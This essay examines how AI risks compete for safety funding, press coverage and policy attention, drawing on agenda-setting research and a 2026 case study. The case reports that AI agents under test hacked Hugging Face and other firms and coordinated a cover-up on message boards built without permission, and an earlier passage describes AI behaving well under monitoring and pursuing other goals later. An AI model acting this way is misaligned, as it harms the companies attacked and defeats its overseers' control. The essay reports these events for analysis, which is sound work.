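# How AI risks compete for safety funding and policy attention

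## The AI risks that compete and what they compete for

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises several kinds of risk. Criminals can use it, engineers can lose control of it, employers can replace staff with it, and a bank's software can wrongly reject loan applicants. Work on any of these risks takes money, skilled people and government time, which are all limited, so the risks compete for them. Foundations, AI companies, government departments, legislatures and the press each decide part of the outcome.

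Resources can be spread very unevenly across AI risks. In 2025 one American philanthropic funder committed $351 million to technical AI safety, which mostly tries to keep AI systems doing what their makers intend, and to related work on securing AI systems and training new specialists, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the risk that AI will hand a few people unchecked power among the most pressing problems in the world, yet it knows of only "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on it, and fewer who do so full time. As a rough comparison, employing fifty people at a generous $300,000 a year each would cost $15 million, less than a twentieth of what that one funder committed.

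80,000 Hours' count excludes the many lawyers, academics and officials who work on concentrated power in general. Including them would make the field look crowded, so how neglected a risk appears depends on how broadly one defines it.

### Five groups of risk

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI. For example, a scammer might train a model on recordings of someone's voice, then use the cloned voice to ask their family for money. More severe misuse includes developing weapons. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) cites a small pharmaceutical company that used generative AI in 2022 to come up with 40,000 chemical nerve agents in less than six hours.

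Accidents and loss of control are harms that nobody intended. Accidents can be mundane. When driving models that had learned American customs for giving way to emergency vehicles shared the road with models that had learned Indian customs, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Loss of control is more serious, because an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. For example, a system might behave well under monitoring and pursue a different goal after release.

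Power concentration is the risk that AI gives a few people, firms or states economic or political power that others can no longer check. In one scenario 80,000 Hours describes, a country trains its military AI to obey the head of state personally rather than the law. That person could then stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to join.

Labour disruption covers the job loss, lower wages and inequality that follow when AI does work that people used to do. For example, an illustrator loses clients to AI-generated pictures, or an employee accepts a pay cut because her employer can now threaten to replace her with AI.

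Everyday harms, such as bias, false information, loss of privacy and environmental damage, come from the ordinary use and running of AI. For instance, Samsung employees leaked confidential company material to OpenAI by using its chatbot ChatGPT for help with their code.

An older and cruder division has only two camps, "ethics" for present social harms and "alignment" or "safety" for the danger of human extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this division and argues against it. The camps overlap and disagree internally. The labels "near term" and "long term" are also misleading, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. The five groups sort risks by the kind of harm and who causes it, without assuming when it will happen.

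### How the choice of categories changes the count

The five groups still overlap, since the same damage can fall under different groups depending on how it came about. If a criminal tells an AI system to break into a company's servers, the event is misuse. If the system breaks in while working on some other task, with no instruction to attack anyone, the event is an accident, or loss of control if its operators cannot readily stop it.

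Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* when they asked 272 experts to rate separate risks. Their list had one entry for weapons and cyberattacks and another for dangerous capabilities in AI systems. The first covered harm that requires a human to wield the AI, while the second covered harm that misuse, misalignment or accident could each cause. They conceded that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

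Labour disruption and power concentration overlap too. 80,000 Hours treats automation as one of the main causes of concentrated power, because income would move from workers to the owners of capital, and governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to serve them. A grant for research on AI and wages could count as funding for work on either risk.

The AI Risk Repository, a public database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how much such decisions matter. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 eligible published frameworks that classify AI risks. They could classify 1,506 of these into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and put each in the one subdomain that fitted best. The table sorts those subdomains into the five groups and adds up their rounded shares.

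| Group | Subdomains of the repository | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams | 16% |
| Accidents and loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; multi-agent risks | 23% |
| Power concentration | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% |
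| Labour disruption | Inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort | 6% |
| Everyday harms | Discrimination and toxic content; privacy; misinformation; environmental harm | 28% |
| No clear home | Attacks on AI systems; overreliance; loss of human agency; competition between developers; governance failure; lack of transparency; AI welfare | about 22% |

Under this classification, accidents and loss of control lead misuse by seven percentage points. Saeri and colleagues' definition would partly support moving one subdomain, dangerous capabilities, into misuse. That move would raise misuse to 21% and lower accidents and loss of control to 18%, reversing their order without any new evidence about either risk.

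The results also depend on whether one counts individual risks or frameworks. Toxic content makes up 8% of the classified risks, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up only 5%. But 60% of frameworks mention cyberattacks and weapons, and only 33% mention toxic content. This is probably because frameworks that cover toxic content list several types separately, such as hate speech, extremism and pornography.

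The starting point also shaped the categories. Slattery and colleagues began with an existing classification of risks from language models, which had six areas, and tried to fit every risk into it. The risks that most often did not fit concerned safety failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or failures of governance. So the team added a seventh domain for safety failures and limitations, which now holds 26% of the classified risks, the largest share of any domain. The list had 23 subdomains in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). A later revision, which Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* summarises, added multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another.

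None of these percentages measures importance. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so the 28% for everyday harms reflects how often authors list them and how finely they divide them. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, paid for the repository. According to the repository's creators, Coefficient Giving had no role in the design or analysis.

### Which risks led the debate, 2014 to 2026

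- **2014–2016:** Loss of control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Roman Yampolskiy's classification of "pathways to dangerous AI" in 2016.
- **2016–2022:** Everyday harms, bias above all. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in risk scores that American courts used. Laura Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 classification of language-model risks put discrimination first and had no area for loss of control.
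- **2023:** Loss of control again. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed, and Bristow and colleagues record the reply of critics that the letter neglected harms already happening. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit in November.
- **2024–2025:** A wider spread. The frameworks that MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists deal with chatbots, robots and AI scientists as well as catastrophic misuse.
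- **2026:** Misuse and power. Weapons and cyberattacks, then power centralization, headed the top concerns that Saeri and colleagues published in June.

### Money, people and official time

Foundations, companies and governments decide how the money is divided. Foundations make grants, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) tracks grant-makers besides Coefficient Giving, such as Longview and Schmidt Sciences. Companies pay for safety teams and for tests of their own models, and governments fund research and public institutes. A foundation can move money to a new risk when its staff change their minds, while a company also has to ship products and a government has to answer to voters and work within a budget cycle.

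Skilled people are harder to move from one risk to another. An engineer who can test a model for dangerous behaviour may know little about labour markets, and a lawyer who understands surveillance cannot quickly switch to auditing neural networks. Employers' hiring and researchers' own choices of problem determine how many people work on each risk. More funding does not automatically produce more skilled people. In 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a programme to encourage more ambitious new AI safety initiatives, which suggests that even a funder with a fast-growing budget sees too few projects it would like to support.

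The third resource is the time of officials and legislators, which governments and legislatures divide when they set their timetables. It may be the scarcest of the three, because donations can't add to it. A committee that spends the spring on deepfakes has less time for job losses. The press can influence how this time is divided, because editors decide how much coverage each risk gets and officials read the news.

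However, a gain for one risk is not necessarily a loss for another. The measures against power concentration that 80,000 Hours finds promising include audits that check whether someone has trained a model to serve their private interests, and better information security inside AI companies. Both could count as technical safety or security work, so part of the $351 million may also protect against power concentration, even though its label doesn't mention that risk. Bristow and colleagues list how zero-sum resources are as one point on which the two supposed camps disagree.

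### Terms for measuring priority

Arguments about neglected risks often go wrong because the two sides measure different things. Three pairs of terms help distinguish those things.

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked about it directly, while salience is how important they rate it against all other issues. If a voter tells a pollster that she is very worried about AI but then names prices, crime and hospitals as the country's main problems, her concern about AI is high but its salience is low.

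The level of a resource is the absolute amount a risk receives, and the share is that amount as a fraction of the total. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its AI safety portfolio in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Suppose one risk received $50 million of this in 2024 and $70 million in 2025. Its level would have risen by $20 million while its share fell from about 30% to 20%. Someone who works on that risk could fairly complain that it was getting a smaller part of the budget, even though the funder was giving it more money. Crowding out, in the strict sense that a rise for one risk causes a fall for another, would require the level to drop.

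Average return is the total benefit so far divided by the total spent. Marginal return is the benefit of the next dollar or hour. Suppose ten teams test whether AI models can help people make bioweapons. Together they have produced 100 units of safety, an average of 10 per team, but the tenth team added only 2, and an eleventh would probably add less than that. A second risk has one team, which has produced 6 units, and another team would add 5. The next grant would therefore do more good on the second risk, even though work on the first has a higher average return.

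For that reason, funders treat neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives, as a sign of high marginal return, but it isn't always a reliable one. Few problems have as few people working on them as AI-enabled power concentration, but 80,000 Hours advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. It thinks the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to help.

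## How issues compete when attention is limited

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how public issues compete for attention. Most of their evidence concerns wars, recessions, pandemics and climate change rather than AI, but the basic idea is general. People, newspapers and governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, so a problem's place on the agenda depends on what other problems there are as well as on how serious it is.

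### How the press shapes the public's list of problems

McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested whether the news influences which issues voters consider important. During the 1968 U.S. presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information.

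The issues voters named most often were the ones the media covered most. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two matched perfectly, was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just following news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own candidate.

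This effect became known as agenda-setting. The press may not change people's opinions about an issue, but it influences which issues they think about. McCombs and Shaw borrowed the idea from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had called the press "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations couldn't prove that the media influenced voters. Editors might have been following their readers' interests, for example. They thought this unlikely, partly because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. But voters in Chapel Hill may have shared the interests of the national audience, which would weaken this argument. The study also compared the town's voters as a group with the media as a group, so it couldn't show that any particular voter came to care about an issue after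 reading about it.

### Why some problems get attention and others don't

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) asked why some problems become famous while others that do as much harm stay obscure. They asked, for instance, why so few people worried about the destruction of the rainforests. They argued that the amount of harm alone could not explain these differences. Saying that the famous problems are more important doesn't explain the differences either, because people disagree about what counts as important.

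In the public arenas model, social problems compete for attention in arenas such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the amount of attention it can give to problems at one time. A newspaper has only so many pages and reporters, and a legislature has only so many days in session.

Several principles influence which problems an arena selects. A problem needs drama, and the drama has to be new each time because audiences tire of repetition. It does better if it fits the culture's preoccupations and the interests of powerful groups. It also has to suit the organisation's routines, such as a newspaper's deadlines or a legislature's calendar. An AI system that shuts down a hospital would satisfy these principles more easily than one that slowly lowers translators' pay, even if the second did more harm in total.

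The arenas also influence one another. A newspaper story can lead to a hearing, which produces more stories, so attention tends to concentrate on a few problems. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists sustain a larger number, and most remain on the margins.

The internet has added arenas with far more room than a newspaper. But Maratea argues in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* that a claim's success online still depends largely on the same principles of selection. Anyone can publish a post about a neglected AI risk, but it may get few readers.

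The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied the idea of limited attention to governments. A government can handle many problems at once by assigning each to a specialised agency or committee. But its leaders can consider only a few at a time, so problems that need their decision have to wait.

Limited attention helps explain why policy can stay the same for years and then change quickly. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, an introductory chapter by Baumgartner and Jones, contrasts negative feedback, in which institutions counteract pressure for change and keep policy stable, with positive feedback, in which one change encourages others in the same direction. A sudden event can start positive feedback by bringing a problem to leaders' attention.

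### Zhu's zero-sum model

If an agenda has fixed room, one issue can gain only as much attention as others lose. Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) expressed this zero-sum idea as an equation and tested it.

Zhu, a communication researcher, began with evidence that the room for issues is limited. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of *The New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. Zhu thought this last limit mattered most, because new television channels could add more news but couldn't give viewers more time or a greater ability to concentrate.

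Earlier studies that followed public opinion over time had usually examined one issue by itself, as though it had no rivals. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that this method overestimated the effect of news coverage by between 30% and 78%. His own model therefore included the competing issues:

ΔP = b Σ(M × Q) − c Σ(N × P)

Here P is the percentage of the public who name an issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in P from one week to the next. M is the number of news stories about the issue. For each competing issue, Q is the percentage who name it and N is the number of stories about it. Σ means adding up the results for all the competing issues. All the values on the right side of the equation come from the week before, and b and c measure how strongly people respond to the news.

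The first half of the equation is the share of the public that an issue gains from its rivals, and the second half is the share it loses to them. Suppose that 40% of the public name a war as the main problem and 30% name the budget deficit. In one week there are 20 stories about the war and 10 about the deficit, and b and c are both 0.005. The war gains 20 × 30 × 0.005 = 3 percentage points from the deficit and loses 10 × 40 × 0.005 = 2 points to it, for a net gain of 1 point. If nobody had named the deficit at the start of the week, the war would have gained nothing from it.

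Zhu tested the model on the three issues Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC, and compared these counts with the results of 16 national polls. If competition were zero-sum, news about each issue should have drawn people away from each of the other two.

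| News about | People worried about | Effect of the news |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | Drew people away, as predicted |
| War | Deficit | Drew people away, as predicted |
| Deficit | Recession | Increased worry about the recession |
| War | Recession | Increased worry about the recession |
| Recession | Deficit | Predicted direction, but could be chance |
| Recession | War | Predicted direction, but could be chance |

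The deficit and the Gulf War competed for public attention much as Zhu expected. War news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as allied forces built up in the Gulf. Deficit news drew people away from the war around the federal government shutdown that October.

News about the deficit or the war, by contrast, made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. Coverage of one problem can therefore draw attention to another if journalists connect them. Zhu also cites a study that found news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Some AI risks have similar connections. A story about AI replacing workers, for example, might also mention the wealth of the companies that own the AI.

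Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of his six results went in the predicted direction. This is fairly weak support for a general rule, since only two of those four were statistically significant, and both came from the same pair of issues. The two results that went the other way were also significant.

The data were also thin. At most 16 of Zhu's 48 weeks contained a real poll, and he estimated the values between polls by drawing straight lines. The three issues made up only 40% of the public's answers, yet Zhu assumed that people moved only among those three. Because he used national totals, he couldn't tell whether individuals had switched from one issue to another.

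When polls ask people to name the single most important problem, one issue can gain only if others lose, even if people have become more worried about all of them. Zhu's results are therefore about salience and don't show whether concern is limited too.

### The finite pool of worry

Some psychologists have also proposed a "finite pool of worry" hypothesis: that people have a limited capacity for worry, and that when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber, who applied the idea to climate change, drew on earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer on how people cope with emotional events.

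*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews several early studies that supported the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about one issue reduces concern about others. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics, and concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during economic downturns. After Japan's earthquake and nuclear disaster in 2011, greater worry about some threats was associated with less worry about others.

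The COVID-19 pandemic offered a better test because it suddenly gave people a large new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. If the pool of worry were finite, the residents' concern about the climate should have fallen.

Concern about climate change hardly changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Answers to three of four questions about how serious it was did not differ significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33%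 chose COVID-19.

Other events between the two surveys could have hidden the effect. School strikes, large climate protests and wildfires in Australia might have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues checked whether people who had heard of these events changed their views more than others did, and found no significant relationship. That makes this explanation less likely, but they acknowledged that the pandemic could have confounded this result too.

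Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million UK tweets and found that the share containing "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. If tweets containing "covid", which made up only 1.5% of the total, had displaced every other topic equally, the share for climate would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Many pandemic tweets would have used other words, but the size of the drop suggests that the two subjects were competing for the same people's time.

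In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about climate change less. This evidence against a finite pool of worry comes partly from Weber, a co-author who did more than anyone else to promote the idea.

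Sisco and colleagues found that people's perception of climate change and the pandemic as parts of one larger problem could not fully explain the results. An earlier presentation of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), also reported that attention to terrorism, which has little to do with the pandemic, fell while worry about it did not.

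Studies disagree on how climate concern changed during the pandemic. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one that found a small decrease in Norway and another that found an increase in several European countries.

Their own research suggests that a severe crisis might even make people more worried about other threats. In a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine in late 2023, 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly concerned about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected relatively little. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and region.

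This is weaker evidence than the British study, because Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed people only once and had no answers from before the war. People who tend to worry may have given high answers to both questions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a small, fixed supply of worry.

Evidence is divided on whether other crises reduce political support for climate action. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than when it discussed only the climate. In another experiment, the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. A new crisis might therefore weaken support for a policy even if people remain just as worried about the problem.

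If AI risks work the same way, voters could stay worried about losing their jobs to AI while the press and politicians turn their attention to cyberattacks. A poll measuring only how worried people are would miss this change. None of these studies tested AI risks, but later experiments by other researchers did.

### When one risk's gain is another's loss

This example uses invented numbers to show how a risk can fall behind other risks and still gain attention. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories a month about three AI risks. Half are about misuse, 30% are about everyday harms such as bias, and 20% are about labour disruption. Each risk has a "drawing power", or how strongly it attracts further attention for its size. After a wave of layoffs, labour disruption has a drawing power of 2, while the others stay at 1.

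Each risk's new share is its old share times its drawing power, divided by the average drawing power. That average, weighted by the old shares, is (0.50 × 1) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) = 1.2. Suppose also that total coverage of the three risks doubles to 200 stories a month.

| Risk | Old share | Drawing power | New share | Stories before | Stories after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.50 | 1 | 0.42 | 50 | 83 |
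| Everyday harms | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 30 | 50 |
| Labour disruption | 0.20 | 2 | 0.33 | 20 | 67 |

Misuse and everyday harms both lose share, even though neither has become less interesting, because the average drawing power has risen above theirs. Both still get more stories than before because total coverage has grown. If the total had stayed at 100, misuse would have dropped to about 42 stories and everyday harms to 25. At a total of 120, both would have kept the same number of stories as before, because coverage would have grown by the same factor as the average drawing power, 1.2.

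Shares of attention or funding add up to one, so if one issue's share rises, at least one other's must fall. Competition for shares is therefore always zero-sum. Competition for the actual number of stories, dollars or hours is zero-sum only if the total is fixed.

The reason the total grew also matters. If the layoffs caused all the extra coverage, then labour disruption brought new attention to the other two risks as well. But if newspapers were going to double their AI coverage anyway, misuse would have had 100 stories without the layoffs, 17 more than the 83 it got. Even then, this wouldn't be crowding out in the strict sense, because coverage of misuse still rose. A count of stories can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show how much coverage each risk would have had without the layoffs.

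The supply of attention is closest to fixed on front pages and in legislative committees. An editor who puts a second AI story on the front page has to leave something else out. A committee can hold longer hearings or set up subcommittees, but its members can't attend two meetings at once.

Even where total attention is fixed, it covers every subject, and AI takes up only part of it. Two AI risks could both reach the front page if stories about prices or crime moved to the inside pages. One AI risk must gain attention at the expense of another only if editors or officials set aside a fixed amount of room for AI.

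Zhu treated the policy agenda as zero-sum by definition and thought budgets were the best way to measure it. But government budgets are more flexible, because a government can raise taxes or borrow to spend more on one problem without cutting another. Once ministers have agreed a budget, choices within it are much closer to zero-sum.

Philanthropy has the most room to grow. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so in principle every risk it funds could have received more money. A foundation may still have to choose between two grants in a given year, but its budget can be larger the next year. Publicity about one risk may also attract donors who would not otherwise have funded work on AI.

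More money may even worsen the shortage of officials' time. If donors pay for ten new groups to work on ten different AI risks, all ten will probably want a hearing from the same committee.

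## How a risk rises on the agenda and falls from it

AI risks compete for attention because the agenda has limited room, but that doesn't explain why people suddenly notice a risk after ignoring it for years, or why they later lose interest. Social scientists have four well-known explanations for these changes, and two events in 2026 give a chance to test them.

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. One man's resignation and warning appear to have drawn much more attention than a breach that AI systems had actually carried out.

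### Four accounts of change

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most problems rises and falls in a cycle that has little to do with changes in the problems themselves. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints his description of its five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be once people take an interest.
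2. **Alarmed discovery.** A dramatic event frightens people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money, and sacrifices from those who benefit from things as they are.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually reaching stage two.
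5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that the government set up during the alarm mostly survive, so the problem still gets more effort than it did before stage two.

The political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested part of this by comparing public concern with changes in government organisations. They found that organisational activity peaked when public concern was at its height or just afterwards. A short period of alarm can therefore matter for a long time if officials create something lasting during it.

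Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not dramatic in themselves. Labour disruption could meet all three conditions if AI replaces some workers while everyone else enjoys cheaper services. Loss of control fits less well, because it threatens everyone and the prospect of human extinction is dramatic.

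In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked why a government takes up an idea at one moment and not another. He described three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as problems. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists often work on for years before anyone wants them. The political stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Sometimes a crisis or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period in which advocates can join a problem to a proposal that politicians are willing to pass. If no proposal is ready, the window closes and little changes, however much attention the problem received.

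In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones argued that a small group of agencies, committees and companies often controls a policy, helped by the policy's favourable public image. Such a group controlled American nuclear power after the Second World War. Once critics had changed nuclear power's image from progress to danger, courts and state regulators became involved and the group lost control. Baumgartner and Jones called their account punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in biology in which species stay the same for long periods and then change quickly.

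In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2004) traced this pattern to what they called disproportionate information processing, in which governments ignore a growing problem for too long, then catch up all at once. Suppose a risk grows by one unit a month, and officials react only when policy is 12 units behind. Policy stays the same for eleven months, then jumps by 12 units in the twelfth. Someone who looked only at the twelfth month would conclude that something exceptional had happened, although the risk grew no faster that month than in the other eleven.

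Thomas Birkland studied the events themselves, including earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. The last condition matters because it gives powerful groups no chance to keep the problem quiet. But someone has to use the event to press for new policies. An organised community of scientists and engineers did this after each earthquake, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

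The four accounts overlap, but each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Account | Its own prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs | Interest fades while the problem remains, as people see what a solution would cost | Interest stays high for many years without a solution |
| Kingdon | Attention changes policy only if a proposal and willing politicians are ready | Governments adopt a major policy that nobody had prepared |
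| Baumgartner and Jones | Long quiet periods end in changes out of proportion to the latest event | Policy adjusts steadily as evidence builds up |
| Birkland | Sudden harm moves a problem up the agenda, above all where an organised group can use it | A mere warning outdoes a real accident |

### The wave of 2023

An earlier rise and fall in attention can be traced further than the one in 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release let millions of people try for themselves what specialists had been describing, though it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it was not a disaster.

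On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom had argued for taking that risk seriously in a book nine years earlier. The statement made news because of who signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers.

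Kingdon's account fits the months that followed. Specialists had already proposed testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to lead on AI safety. In November his government hosted the first AI Safety Summit and announced an institute to do this testing.

The debate then spread to other risks in 2024 and 2025, as Downs would expect, although nobody had found a reliable way to control very capable AI systems. The British institute survived under a new name, which also fits his fifth stage. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. Measures adopted in response to an alarm seem to be less durable than Downs thought when a leader's successor can revoke them alone.

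### The breach and the resignation

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach in late July 2026. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes the weeks that followed. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. In late August, outside researchers published a detailed report on the original attack. About 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and an attempted cover-up on message boards they had built without permission.

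Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. By the following week, his post on X had more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and CNN, CBS and Fox News had all interviewed him. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) called AI risk the "consensus top story" on the American evening newscasts in mid-September. Bonilla was writing for a conservative media-monitoring group that disliked the coverage.

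In October, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the hacks had received "orders of magnitude" less attention than Coxon later did. They gave no counts of stories or viewers to support this. There are no figures for the breach comparable to those for Coxon's post, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. The resignation very probably got more attention, but how much more is unknown.

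They give three reasons for the weak response to the hacks: few people rank AI high among the country's problems, stories about hacking are routine, and this attack is not known to have hurt any member of the public. The resignation, by contrast, came with a frightening prediction that the AI safety community was eager to spread. It also drew attention to the many executives who think AI may well cause a catastrophe and are still racing to build it.

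Two of these reasons, the lack of visible victims and low salience, cannot explain the difference between the events because they applied to both. The content of the threat is a more likely explanation. Readers can easily picture themselves among the victims of human extinction, but an attack on a software company looks like the company's problem.

A community ready to amplify the story helped it spread. Coxon's account had shown almost no activity before, so his post depended on other people to share it. The conservative site Townhall reported in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) that three well-known AI safety advocates reposted it within 15 minutes, and treated this as a possible sign of a planned campaign. Coxon denied working with any third party. The Greek news site Newsit reported that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members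 of the AI safety community for advice. The *Washington Post* found little evidence for the accusation that he was a plant, according to Althouse's *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), which quotes and criticises the newspaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone coordinated the response.

But the same community had tried to draw attention to the hacks, and its members were frustrated that the public didn't respond. At least two people had also resigned with warnings before Coxon and drawn less public attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its decisions. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that the world was in peril from AI and other risks.

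Conditions may have changed between February and September. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his view, the Hugging Face breach and other news about AI dried the ground, so one more resignation started a fire. This resembles Jones and Baumgartner's account, in which pressure builds unseen until a minor event releases it. If Lambert is right, the breach was partly responsible for the attention Coxon received, and counting stories about each event would understate the breach's influence.

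Comparing Sharma and Coxon supports this view only weakly. Coxon's warning was blunter and came with a deadline, the end of the decade. He had also given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview. Either difference could have mattered as much as the hacks did.

Birkland's account explains this case least well, because a warning had more effect on the agenda than an actual accident. But the breach was a poor example of a focusing event. The public learned about it in stages over more than a month, and the direct damage was to a company that few voters had heard of.

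The breach may have mattered more to officials than the resignation. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents at which one senator displayed a slide about Hugging Face. An observer he quotes thought all the senators already knew plenty of details about the incident. A legal group sued OpenAI over the hack, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Investigators and courts need an act to examine, which a resignation doesn't give them.

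Coxon's resignation seems to have made politicians more willing to listen. Nate Soares, a researcher who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the resignation, he planned to meet one member of Congress, and about six came to ask questions such as "What do we do?"

In Kingdon's terms, a window had opened before many politicians had chosen a proposal. Some advocates wanted a global treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI, but Understanding AI considered such a treaty unlikely in the short term. The House of Representatives had also just begun a seven-week recess. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht recommends preparing policies before the public becomes interested, because high public attention makes AI policy volatile. Once people are worried about jobs, for example, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever its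 cause.

### How far AI rose among voters' priorities

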